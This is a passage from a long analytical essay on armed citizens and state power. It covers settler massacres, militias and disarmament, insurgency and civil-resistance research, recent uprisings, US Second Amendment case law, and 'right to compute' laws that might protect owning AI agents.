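In August 1864 Governor John Evans of Colorado Territory authorised citizens to kill any hostile Indians they met, according to Colorado.wiki's *Colonel John Chivington and Sand Creek*. With permission from Washington, he also raised the 3rd Colorado Cavalry, a federally funded regiment of 100-day volunteers. The National Park Service describes them as farmers, miners, merchants and craftsmen whom people in Denver mocked as "the Bloodless Third" because they had not fought anyone.

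On 29 November, when their enlistment was nearly over, Colonel John Chivington led them and part of the longer-serving 1st Colorado against a Cheyenne and Arapaho village at Sand Creek. The villagers flew an American flag and a white flag, and believed the army was protecting them. According to the National Park Service's *Sand Creek Massacre National Historic Site*, about 675 soldiers killed more than 230 of the roughly 700 people there.

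Captain Silas Soule of the 1st Colorado refused to let his company fire. His account of the massacre helped prompt federal investigations, and Evans lost his post, but nobody faced a criminal trial. Federal commanders were also partly to blame. Clio's *Sand Creek Massacre National Historic Site* quotes a telegram to Chivington in which General Samuel Curtis wrote, "I want no peace till the Indians suffer more".

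### Did self-government make settlers more violent?

Distant rulers sometimes tried to hold settlers back. In October 1763, after Native nations had captured eight British forts in a war associated with the Ottawa leader Pontiac, George III issued a proclamation to prevent more such wars. It forbade colonists to buy Native land privately or to settle west of the Appalachian watershed, and ordered those already living there to leave.

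Britain could not enforce the king's ban against armed settlers, at least not at a cost anyone was willing to pay. It had only a few thousand soldiers for a huge territory, and colonists rioted when Parliament tried to tax them to fund the army. Land speculators, including George Washington, expected the ban to be temporary and kept looking for good land. Local people also protected colonists who killed Native people. In January 1768 Frederick Stump and his servant murdered ten Native people in Pennsylvania. The authorities jailed Stump, but an armed crowd freed him, and he never stood trial. New treaties soon moved the boundary west, and in 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt, its main post on the upper Ohio.

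Mann (2005) generalizes from such cases in *The Dark Side of Democracy*: "The more settlers controlled colonial institutions, the more murderous the cleansing." He uses "cleansing" to mean removing an ethnic group from a territory. Settlers wanted the land for themselves, while kings, churches and trading companies often wanted taxpayers, converts, allies or peace. Settlers who governed themselves also chose the sheriffs, juries and legislators who might have punished them, and the people they attacked had no vote.

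Mann limits the claim to "certain contexts" and thinks stable democracies that protect minorities are unlikely to commit mass murder. His earlier essay, also called *The Dark Side of Democracy* (1999), uses settlers to challenge the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's claim that democracies commit virtually no genocide. Rubinstein's *Murderous moves or fair measures?* replies that the institutions of genuine democracies reduce ethnic hatred. That may be true for people those institutions include, but California's institutions kept Indians from voting or testifying against whites.

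German South West Africa, now Namibia, is harder for Mann to explain because settlers there had little power over the government. When the Herero rebelled in 1904, Kaiser Wilhelm II sent General Lothar von Trotha, who pushed aside a governor willing to negotiate. In October, Trotha ordered his soldiers to shoot every Herero man they found in the colony and to drive the women and children into the desert. By 1908 well over half of the Herero had died, along with about half of the neighbouring Nama. Some settlers objected because they wanted the Herero as workers. In the 1860s the Russian tsar's army, which also answered to no voters, drove hundreds of thousands of Circassians from the Caucasus, and a great many died.

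Democracy did not create the desire for other people's land. Mann concedes in *Democracy and Ethnic War* that migrating settlers sometimes slaughtered the people they displaced long before modern times. Distant rule also failed to save the San. British officials began trying to stop the commandos in 1798, but over the next century settlers still destroyed most of what remained of San society, though more gradually than before.

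Mann's rule works best for comparing settlers with the distant government of the same colony. Settlers were usually the more violent of the two, and giving them more power removed a restraint, though a weak one. The rule is much less reliable for predicting which colonies were the deadliest, because a regular army could kill huge numbers of people once its commander decided to.

### Keeping weapons from people inside the country

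Armed citizens also lived among people they had excluded from citizenship. South Carolina, where enslaved people soon outnumbered whites, set up slave patrols in 1704 and later merged them with the militia. Patrollers stopped Black travellers, searched cabins for weapons and whipped people who had no pass. In September 1739 about 20 enslaved men broke into a store near the Stono River, took its guns and set out for Spanish Florida, where they expected to be free. Dozens joined them, and they killed more than 20 whites. Armed planters and militiamen caught up with them the same day and killed many. The militia protected white colonists' liberty and kept most of the colony's people enslaved. The federal militia law of 1792 enrolled only white men.

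About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and some brought their rifles home. In 1865 Mississippi made it a crime for freed people to keep a gun without a licence from local officials. Congress overrode such laws, and Republican governments in several southern states formed militias with many Black members. White paramilitary groups made these militias a main target. In 1871 South Carolina's governor tried to calm York County by recalling the weapons of its Black companies. Jim Williams, a militia captain, refused to give his up, and the Ku Klux Klan hanged him.

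After a disputed election in Louisiana, Black Republicans, some of them veterans, guarded the courthouse in the town of Colfax. On 13 April 1873 about 150 white men attacked them with rifles and a small cannon, then set fire to the building. They killed between 60 and 150 Black men, dozens of whom had already surrendered. Three white men died. The defenders were armed, mostly with shotguns, but the attackers had better weapons and many of them had served in the Confederate army. Federal troops were too far away to help.

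Federal prosecutors charged nearly 100 men but convicted only three, of conspiring to violate the victims' rights. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the Supreme Court overturned those convictions. It held that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government, and that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, restrained states but not private people. A Black man whose neighbours took his gun therefore had to ask his state for help. Within about a year, opponents of Black voting controlled every southern state government.

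### When outsiders had guns too

In *Thundersticks* (2016), the historian David Silverman shows that colonial bans on selling guns to Native Americans largely failed because Dutch, English and French traders competed for their business. In the 1640s the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, acquired hundreds of guns, mainly through the Dutch. Among the neighbouring Wendat, or Huron, the French sold guns only to converts to Christianity. In 1649 the Haudenosaunee broke up the Wendat confederacy. They stayed independent for more than a century afterwards, partly by playing the English and French against each other.

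A nation with only one supplier was much less secure. The Westo of the Savannah River captured other Native people and sold them to colonists for guns. In 1680 Carolina's colonists armed a rival group and destroyed the Westo. In New England, the Wampanoag leader Metacom went to war with the colonists in 1675. He ran short of gunpowder after the Mohawk, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, attacked his men near the markets of Albany. The San captured guns from the farmers but also had no steady source of powder, shot or flints.

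In New Zealand, the danger was greatest while some groups had guns and others did not. The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and came home with several hundred muskets, which his men used to attack tribes that had few. The Musket Wars killed, by an often-quoted estimate, 20,000 of about 100,000 Māori between 1807 and the early 1840s, though nobody kept a count. The fighting declined in the 1830s, once most tribes had muskets. Exhaustion and the spread of Christianity probably helped too.

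The rough formula for revolts illustrates why it is dangerous for muskets to spread unevenly. Suppose two tribes have 500 warriors each, so either has a 50 percent chance of winning. If muskets make a warrior three times as effective, the first tribe to get them has a chance of 1,500/(1,500 + 500), or 75 percent. If a tribe gains 60 from victory and loses 100 from defeat, attacking is worthwhile only when its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent. The tribe therefore attacks while it alone has muskets and stops once its neighbour has caught up. This calculation leaves out revenge and prestige, which also motivated the real wars.

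Some neighbours never matched the settlers' weapons, and nearly all of them were killed or enslaved. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, some of whom had lost land in the Musket Wars, sailed to the Chatham Islands. The Moriori there had renounced killing centuries earlier and decided to offer peace. The newcomers killed around 300 of perhaps 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Griqua, a people of largely Khoikhoi and European descent, had likewise moved beyond the Cape frontier with guns and cattle. In 1830 a Griqua named Willem Barend wanted to kill all the San because they took Griqua cattle. Within a few years, according to Adhikari's *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, Griqua commandos had killed nearly all the San in their region. De Prada-Samper notes that the farmers who organised commandos were "not always white".

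Guns gave Māori some power against the colonial state. Britain needed more than 12,000 soldiers to invade the Waikato region in 1863 and 1864. In 1867, partly to secure peace, New Zealand's parliament gave all Māori men the vote and created four Māori seats. This was a real concession, but the government also confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land.

Guns helped Black southerners more in the 1950s and 1960s than they had at Colfax. In October 1957 Klansmen drove past the home of a Black doctor in Monroe, North Carolina, and fired at it. Robert Williams and members of his rifle club fired back from behind sandbags, and the Klansmen fled. The town soon banned Klan motorcades. In 1964 Black men in Jonesboro, Louisiana, founded the Deacons for Defense and Justice to guard civil rights workers. In July 1965 a Deacon in Bogalusa, another Louisiana town, shot and wounded a white man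 during an attack on marchers. Within days a federal judge ordered the local police to protect demonstrators, and the Justice Department then sued the Klan.

The Klansmen of the 1960s were mostly part-timers who expected victims not to shoot back, so the Deacons only had to make raids too risky. The federal government was also moving towards supporting civil rights in the 1960s, whereas in the 1870s it had been giving up on them. The historian Lance Hill argues that the Deacons forced Washington to act by making it fear a wider armed conflict. That is plausible for Bogalusa, but federal officials were already under pressure from years of nonviolent protest.

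Armed Black people who confronted the government itself got a different response. California's legislature banned carrying loaded guns in public in 1967, after Black Panthers with loaded guns began following police patrols in Oakland.

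## Can lightly armed people still resist a modern army?

The Deacons for Defense faced part-time Klansmen who retreated when someone shot back. A modern army has tanks and aircraft, and its soldiers keep returning after they meet resistance. Whether people with rifles can resist one depends on their aim. They may want to stop repression by keeping soldiers and police from arresting or killing people in their town, to drive out a foreign army by inflicting enough losses that it leaves, or to take power. People who argue about armed citizens often treat success at one of these aims as evidence about another.

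The Boers, some of whose ancestors had ridden in the Cape commandos, fought Britain from 1899 to 1902. After the British captured the first Boer capital in March 1900, the Boer commanders narrowly decided to continue as guerrillas. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) explains that guerrillas must leave their farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands, because they avoid battle and attack where the enemy is weak. The Boer commanders were counting on British restraint, but the British put the families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. The guerrillas tied down a much larger army for two years but could not protect their families.

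### Why states began to lose to insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, collected data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas. Before the First World War, great powers defeated insurgents in 81 percent of cases and other states did so in 80 percent. Afterwards, the figures fell to 40 percent and 33 percent.

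Those percentages count a compromise as a failure for the state, so they don't mean that insurgents now usually take power. The Colombian guerrilla group M-19, for example, disarmed in return for becoming a legal party, which Lyall and Wilson class as a draw. Rebels can also make gains after a war that is classed as a state win. The Boer War counts as a British win, although a Boer general became prime minister of South Africa eight years later. The nineteenth-century data probably leave out some rebels whom a state wiped out along with their whole society, so the real decline in state victories may have been even steeper.

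Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanization, the replacement of foot soldiers with tanks, trucks and aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from local people, often by force. Through this contact, soldiers learned who held power in a village, who resented whom and who might inform. A mechanized army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from outside, lives on large bases and has fewer men on foot. It knows less about who the insurgents are, so it punishes innocent people along with guilty ones. People who expect punishment either way have more reason to join the rebels.

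To test this, they ranked armies since 1918 by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The least mechanized quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized quarter had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter cut a state's expected chance of winning by 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 89 percent. The chance fell further, by 87 percent, when insurgents had both outside aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country. It fell by 59 percent when the state was a foreign occupier. Mountains made no detectable difference. All these percentages are rough, and the interval for the 87 percent figure includes a fall of 119 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

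Soldiers who fought in Iraq tend to think better of armour. Van Wie argues in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* that how an army uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has. When an American armoured brigade reached the Iraqi city of Ramadi in 2006, insurgents controlled most of the city and attacked close to 100 times a day. The brigade cleared districts with tanks, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more patrols on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months, but local tribes also turned against al-Qaeda then, so the brigade's tactics were not the only cause.

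The wider evidence on mechanization is mixed. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) examined conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and found no link between how mechanized a government's forces were and how many civilians they deliberately killed. If mechanization left armies badly informed, they might have killed more. Rebels facing mechanized armies did kill more civilians, perhaps because they were losing and used coercion to get supplies and stop civilians from informing on them. Mehrl considers it unresolved how mechanization affects who wins.

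Paul MacDonald's explanation is political. He thinks the wars did not change fundamentally, but that nineteenth-century empires had more political will, less foreign interference, more local collaborators and more freedom to choose their battles. Lyall and Wilson's own results on foreign help support him. So does the spread of better small arms, because foreign governments supplied the weapons that made later insurgents much better armed than their grandparents. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same name describes how both sides in the Second World War shipped semi-automatic rifles, mortars and machine guns to Asia and Africa, where returning colonial powers then faced trained local soldiers who still had them.

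Arreguín-Toft looked at a broader set of wars, in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces together. The stronger side won 88 percent of them between 1800 and 1849 but only 49 percent between 1950 and 1999. He attributes this to the strategies the two sides used. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's army, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will. If both sides fight directly, the stronger one can use all its power and should win quickly. If the weaker side responds to a direct attack with guerrilla warfare, the war drags on until the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience.

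The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) reports that the stronger side won 77 percent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, but only 36 percent of the 22 in which they used opposite ones. That fits the theory that opposite approaches help the weaker side, though 22 wars is a small sample. It also reports that weaker sides began to win more often even when both used the same approach, from 7 percent of those wars in 1800–49 to 32 percent in 1950–2003, so choice of strategy can't be the whole explanation for their growing success.

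The theory also implies that successful guerrillas can make a government more willing to hurt the people they live among, an ugly result for anyone who hopes to stop repression. Arreguín-Toft counts deliberate attacks on civilians as an indirect strategy, so a strong army that uses them against guerrillas should do better than one that seeks battle. Such attacks do not always work, however. The Soviet army attacked civilians in Afghanistan in the 1980s and still left without winning.

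### Why dictators became harder to overthrow

A dictator who loses may go to prison or die, so he has much more reason to keep shooting than a foreign army, which can go home. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) studied whether better weapons help him stay in power, using data on 29 military technologies in all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They combined the technologies into one index, giving each the same weight. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* lists the categories of technology as small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters.

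A dictator who expects a revolt may buy more weapons, so comparing well-armed and badly armed dictators would be misleading. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how well armed a country is but should not affect its politics in any other way. They chose the weapons that other countries have, giving more weight to nearby countries. If a country's neighbours acquire tanks, it tends to acquire them sooner too, whatever its own people are doing. Hariri and Wingender then checked whether weapons made democracy less likely, using only the differences in weapons that this variable predicts.

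Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, among autocracies at a given level of income, those with better weapons than the median were only half as likely to democratize. According to the University of Copenhagen, the best-armed autocracies were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in any given year than the worst-armed. If one autocracy had a 2.6 percent chance each year and another had a 1.3 percent chance, the first would have a 55 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 30 years and the second a 32 percent chance.

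Popular uprisings contributed to about two-thirds of the democratizations in the data. But resistance significantly raised the chance of democracy only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development. Western European countries developed machine guns and a large middle class at about the same time. Elsewhere, rulers could buy the guns decades before most of their subjects had the money or education to organise resistance. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes follow-up research that links this gap to more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies since 1850. Modern weapons also let rulers fight with smaller armies, which gave them less reason to offer the vote in exchange for military service.

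The design's weak point is its assumption that neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics only through that country's own weapons. Neighbours also trade, fight wars and copy each other's revolutions, as Europeans did in 1848 and 1989. Hariri and Wingender checked that their instrument did not predict income, trade or war. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) re-ran the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. They gave older weapons less weight and left out each country, decade and world region in turn, and the main results barely changed.

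Sen and colleagues were less sure about the checks on the instrument. They shuffled its values among the observations 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce links as strong as the real ones. This never happened for trade, and it happened once for income and 21 times for wars between states, which suggests that the instrument may be related to all three after all. However, the shuffling was crude because it broke up the instrument's pattern across time and place, which can make chance links look rarer than they are. The result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but not to dismiss the finding.

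Hariri and Wingender see their results as support for Orwell's rule about expensive weapons and despotism. These results conflict with Lyall and Wilson's less than they seem to. Tanks and helicopters are good at clearing a crowd out of a capital, where soldiers can see their targets, but much less useful for finding a few hundred guerrillas among a million villagers. A dictator can therefore stay in power for years without controlling the countryside.

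### Armed and unarmed campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory. It reports that 53 percent of the mainly unarmed campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the armed ones, and attributes the gap mostly to the number of participants. Unarmed campaigns averaged about 200,000 participants and armed ones about 50,000, since far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla band. A large crowd is also more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, which makes soldiers less willing to fire and more likely to change sides.

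People may take up guns mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, so armed campaigns may have had worse chances from the start. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for the type of government and its strength, but nobody can measure hopelessness well. The same problem affects their finding on repression. According to Peace Science Digest, 68 percent of armed campaigns between 1955 and 2013 suffered mass killings, compared with 23 percent of unarmed ones. Guns may have provoked some of those killings, but some rebels may have taken up guns because the killing had begun. The figures are no evidence that weapons usually make a government hold back.

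Both kinds of campaign have since become less successful. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that over the previous eight years the success rate had dropped to 33 percent for unarmed campaigns and 10 percent for armed ones. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* later put the rates since 2010 at under 34 percent and 8 percent. It attributes the decline partly to the size of the movements. Yet *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts 96 new unarmed campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade. Peace Science Digest reports that governments used some lethal violence against 92 percent of unarmed campaigns after 2007, up from 80 percent before. These counts end before 2021, when an armed movement won one of the most complete victories of recent decades.

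### Afghanistan, Myanmar, Ukraine and Iran

The Taliban fought with rifles, rocket launchers and roadside bombs against more than 100,000 foreign soldiers at the peak of the war in Afghanistan. The Americans and their allies brought in heavier armoured vehicles and used drones and night raids to kill many Taliban commanders, but the Taliban replaced them and waited. Their senior leaders lived in Pakistan, where American ground troops could not follow. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and in August 2021 the Taliban took almost every provincial capital, including Kabul, in ten days.

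Many Afghan soldiers had gone unpaid, and garrisons surrendered after local elders negotiated terms. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the most important cause of the army's collapse was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors. The contractors had kept the Afghan air force flying, so the government's army depended on foreign supply at least as much as the Taliban did.

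After Kabul fell in 2021, fighters in the Panjshir valley tried to hold out against the Taliban, as the valley had done in the 1990s. They had guns and mountains, but the Taliban now controlled the routes to the Tajikistan border, across which Russia and Iran had sent supplies in the 1990s. The Taliban claimed the valley after about three weeks. Neither side's weapons had done much to protect Afghan civilians, more than 40,000 of whom had died in the war since 2001.

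Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and killed hundreds of unarmed protesters over the next few months. Some survivors formed defence groups with little more than hunting guns. Others went to the borderlands, where ethnic armies had fought the state for decades and could train and arm them. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked army posts across the north-east, and in August 2024 one of them captured Lashio, where the army had a regional headquarters. The resistance used small commercial drones as a cheap substitute for aircraft.

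The generals adapted by conscripting young people from 2024, acquiring more drones and jamming equipment, and bombing towns they had lost. China, which had tolerated the 2023 offensive, then closed border crossings and pressed the ethnic armies to stop. In April 2025 the force that had captured Lashio handed it back. Thousands of soldiers and police had deserted by then, but hardly any whole units had changed sides. By early 2026 the resistance still kept the army's foot soldiers out of large areas, but the army's aircraft could still reach them, and the resistance had not taken power.

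People who argue for an armed citizenry often cite Ukraine because its government gave guns to volunteers when Russia invaded in February 2022. Officials reported handing out about 18,000 guns in Kyiv in the first days. Many volunteers joined the Territorial Defence Forces, which guarded checkpoints and hunted for infiltrators. The force was part of Ukraine's military and under army command. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and two colleagues concluded in a 2022 study for RUSI, a British defence institute, that massed fire from two artillery brigades did most to stop the attack on Kyiv.

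People under Russian occupation had fewer options. In March 2022 residents of Kherson demonstrated in front of Russian soldiers, who broke up the crowds with stun grenades and gunfire and arrested organisers. Some residents then secretly reported Russian positions to the Ukrainian army. The Russians left in November because Ukrainian artillery had wrecked the bridges they used for supplies.

Cheap drones have changed the war more than rifles have. By 2025, according to Ukrainian and Western estimates, drones caused most of the casualties, and many cost only a few hundred dollars each. Both sides adapted within months. When jammers cut the radio links, engineers guided some drones through long optical fibres. Such drones look democratic on Orwell's test, but Ukraine and Russia use them by the million, and both countries rely on factories and Chinese parts. Ukrainian units also rely on Starlink,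 the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A group of citizens could surprise an army with a few purchased drones, but they would need something close to a state behind them to keep up once the army had responded.

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of the currency. They spread to every province and became a revolt against the Islamic Republic. On 8 and 9 January the government shut down the internet, and its forces shot large numbers of people. It later acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, while HRANA, an activist news agency, had counted around 7,000 by February. Some protesters attacked police stations, and members of the security forces also died, but most protesters had no guns. People used smuggled Starlink terminals to send videos out of the country, and the government jammed the terminals. The protesters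 had no refuge inside Iran and no foreign army supplying them. Above all, the Revolutionary Guards and the police did not change sides.

Guns might have saved some of those people, but Syria is a discouraging comparison. Syrians took up arms in 2011 after Bashar al-Assad's forces shot protesters, and they had help from army deserters and foreign governments. Assad stayed in power for 13 more years with Russian and Iranian support, while hundreds of thousands of people died. Rebels took Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks. They started from a province where Turkish troops had helped to shield them, Assad's allies were busy with other wars, and most of his soldiers stopped fighting.

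### Do guns at home restrain governments?

The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated that at the end of 2017 civilians owned 857 million guns, armies 133 million and police 23 million. Most governments are secure despite this, so the number of guns alone does not decide who obeys whom.

The United States had the most civilian guns, about 120 per 100 people, and Yemen came second with 53. Ali Abdullah Saleh still ruled Yemen for more than three decades, and the Houthis, an armed movement that jails its critics, have controlled the capital since 2014. Iraq had about 20 guns per 100 people, the same as France and Germany. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, had 17 and Russia had 12. Japan and South Korea, both democracies, had fewer than one.

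These figures rule out the simple claim that a country with many privately owned guns will be free, but they don't prove that guns are useless against tyranny. Many of the figures are guesses, because most countries have no complete register. Civil war makes people buy guns, and a frightened ruler may confiscate them, so gun ownership can be a result of politics as well as a cause. National averages also can't show whether a gun in one house stopped a small gang of police or vigilantes, as the Deacons' guns sometimes did.

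Iraq in 1991 is a closer test, because many households owned guns under Saddam Hussein's dictatorship. After his army's defeat in Kuwait, rebels and deserting soldiers took control of most provinces. Saddam still had loyal troops, and the ceasefire allowed him to fly his helicopters. His forces killed tens of thousands of people. American, British and French aircraft then protected the Kurds in the north, who had experienced fighters and went on to govern themselves. Rebels in the south got no comparable help and lost.

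South Koreans, who own almost no private guns, stopped an attempt at military rule. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Unarmed citizens crowded around the building, and staff blocked the doors with furniture. Many of the soldiers were plainly reluctant to use force. Lawmakers climbed the fences to get in and voted the decree down within about three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

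## Could a right to own an AI agent be modelled on the right to bear arms?

Americans have a constitutional right to keep guns at home, whether or not those guns restrain governments. A city that bans ordinary handguns will lose in court even if the ban would save lives. Some state legislators want comparable protection for computers, including those that run AI, and Montana passed a law to provide it in 2025.

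### The right to arms since 1689

The English version of the right to bear arms was weak. James II, a Catholic, had disarmed some Protestants. After he fled, Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights of 1689 that Protestants could have arms for their defence "suitable to their conditions and as allowed by law". The words "as allowed by law" left Parliament free to narrow the right. A Game Act of 1671 already forbade people without substantial land to keep guns, and in 1997 Parliament banned almost all private handguns in Great Britain.

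The Second Amendment, which the American states ratified in 1791, limits the legislature itself. It calls a well regulated militia necessary to a free state and provides that "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms, shall not be infringed". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this right belongs to individuals and not only to militiamen. Dick Heller carried a gun at work as a security officer, but Washington, D.C. would not let him keep a handgun at home. The Court identified self-defence as the amendment's "central" concern, and in 2010 it applied the right to the states as well as the federal government. The Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026) reviews *Heller* and the cases that followed it.

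In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court extended the right to cover carrying handguns outside the home and set a two-step test for gun laws. A judge first asks whether the law restricts ordinary people in keeping or carrying arms. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's history of gun regulation. The best evidence is an old law that restricted guns in a similar way for a similar reason, especially if many places had such laws and people accepted them. The judge may not simply weigh the law's benefits against its drawbacks.

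The Court used this test in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) to uphold a federal gun ban for people under domestic violence restraining orders. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the earlier rulings did not require "a law trapped in amber" (Fortune, 2024). Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Bruen* opinion, dissented because he found no historical regulation that justified the ban.

In *Wolford*, the Court struck down a Hawaii law that banned people with carry permits from taking a gun into a shop or restaurant without the owner's express consent. Hawaii cited colonial laws against hunting on other people's land without permission, but six of the nine justices thought those laws were about poaching. Hawaii also cited an 1865 Louisiana law, which the majority dismissed because legislators had passed it to disarm Black people. Critics think the method lets judges choose the history they like,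 as in The New Republic's *The Supreme Court's Gun Rulings Are Cherry-Picking American History*.

A judge who applied the *Bruen* test to AI would find few relevant historical laws. In 1784 New York limited how much gunpowder a household could keep, because of the danger of fire. One judge might accept that as a precedent for limiting how much computing power a person can stockpile, while another might reject it because computers, unlike gunpowder, don't explode. The strength of the right would depend mostly on which comparisons the judge found persuasive.

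### What would the right protect in an agent?

People have defended the right to arms as a means of self-defence, as a check on tyranny and as part of a citizen's duty to serve in the militia. Applied to AI agents, these reasons support different rights.

For self-defence, a person needs an agent that can handle likely opponents, such as a scammer or a dishonest landlord. A subscription to a company's service would usually be enough, as long as the government could not forbid it. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court protected handguns partly because Americans overwhelmingly choose them for self-defence. The same reasoning would protect popular agents, even if they were not the most powerful.

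To serve as a check on tyranny, agents would need more independence. The government could disable millions of rented agents with one order to the company that runs them. To avoid this, a person would need a computer at home and a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and that the model needs to run. The model would also have to be capable enough to be of some use against the government's own systems.

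American courts have moved away from the idea that the right to bear arms exists so that citizens can match the government's force. In *United States v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court refused to protect a short-barrelled shotgun because nobody had shown that it was useful to a militia, which implied that military weapons had the best claim to protection. The *Heller* majority accepted that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks, but said this did not change the right. People who want citizens to match the government's AI would therefore be copying the part of gun law that courts now rely on least.

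Basing the right on civic duty would favour universal access. The militia law of 1792 obliged men to own muskets because the country expected them to serve in the militia. If a state expected every citizen to check local budgets or comment on new rules with an agent's help, it would have a reason to provide the agent. It would also have a reason to set standards for the agent, so civic duty is a poor basis for a right to an agent that the state can't control.

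### Montana's right to compute

Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's law on 16 April 2025, according to Lee's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*. Its operative section, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and so infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

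This wording resembles *strict scrutiny*, the hardest test American courts normally apply to a law. Someone challenging an ordinary business regulation must usually show that it has no rational basis, which is nearly impossible. Under Montana's test, the government must justify the restriction. Adam Thierer, one of the movement's best-known supporters, describes innovators under such a law as "innocent until proven guilty" in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

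In a hypothetical example, a Montana county worried about electrical fires wants to require a permit for any home computer that can run a large AI model. Under the usual test, a plausible risk of fire would be enough to justify the permit. Under the new one, the county would need evidence of the risk and would have to explain why it could not inspect the wiring instead.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computing resources broadly to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, platforms, services and machine learning, so it covers a device at home, a model's weights and a company's service. The Act also lists some interests that count as compelling, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances that data centres cause.

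The Act restrains only Montana's state and local governments, so it does not affect federal law or stop a company from closing a customer's account. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a conflicting law. Because the Act protects only "lawful purposes", the legislature can also shrink the right by making more purposes unlawful. In these respects it is closer to the English right of 1689 than to the Second Amendment. A Montanan could probably use it effectively against a city or a state agency, but hardly against the legislature.

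Some supporters credit the Act with a safeguard it lacks. Lee says it includes a duty to let people take back control of critical infrastructure from an AI system, as does the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*. The bill's title once mentioned shutdown capabilities, but legislators replaced that wording with a reference to a risk management policy, which the operator doesn't have to write until after deploying the system.

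### New Hampshire and later bills

New Hampshire considered a measure much closer to the Second Amendment. In January 2025 Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative, proposed a constitutional amendment under which the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". "It's like the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment," he told Pluribus News. He got the idea from Steve Cobb, who had moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, a campaign to settle libertarians there. Cobb was mainly worried about a California bill that would have put safety requirements on the most powerful AI models.

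As Lee points out, Ammon's amendment had no exceptions. Courts find the exceptions to the Second Amendment in the history of gun regulation, but computers have no comparable history, so judges would have had to invent the limits. A House committee voted 17–0 against the proposal in November 2025, according to Plural Policy's *CACR 6* (2025). The full House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records. Ammon had called it a "conversation starter", so he may not have expected it to pass.

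Supporters then tried an ordinary bill, HB 1124, with a test like Montana's. The bill derives the right from the state constitution's protections for property, expression and privacy, according to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). The Mackinac Center reports that the bill's sponsor had an AI tool testify for it. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill reached the Senate in spring 2026 but ended in interim study and did not become law.

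In August 2025, ALEC, a nonprofit that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, adopted a model bill that other states can copy. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* closely follows the structure of Montana's law and repeats its preamble's warning that powerful computing resources may pose a high risk to public health and safety. By March 2026, according to the Mackinac Center, Ohio's bill had had four committee hearings and South Carolina's was in committee. A 2025 Idaho bill would have gone further by stopping state and local governments from disrupting the development or use of AI, but it stalled in committee.

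Most state legislation is moving away from a right to own an AI agent. States enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

### Do these laws mainly protect data centres?

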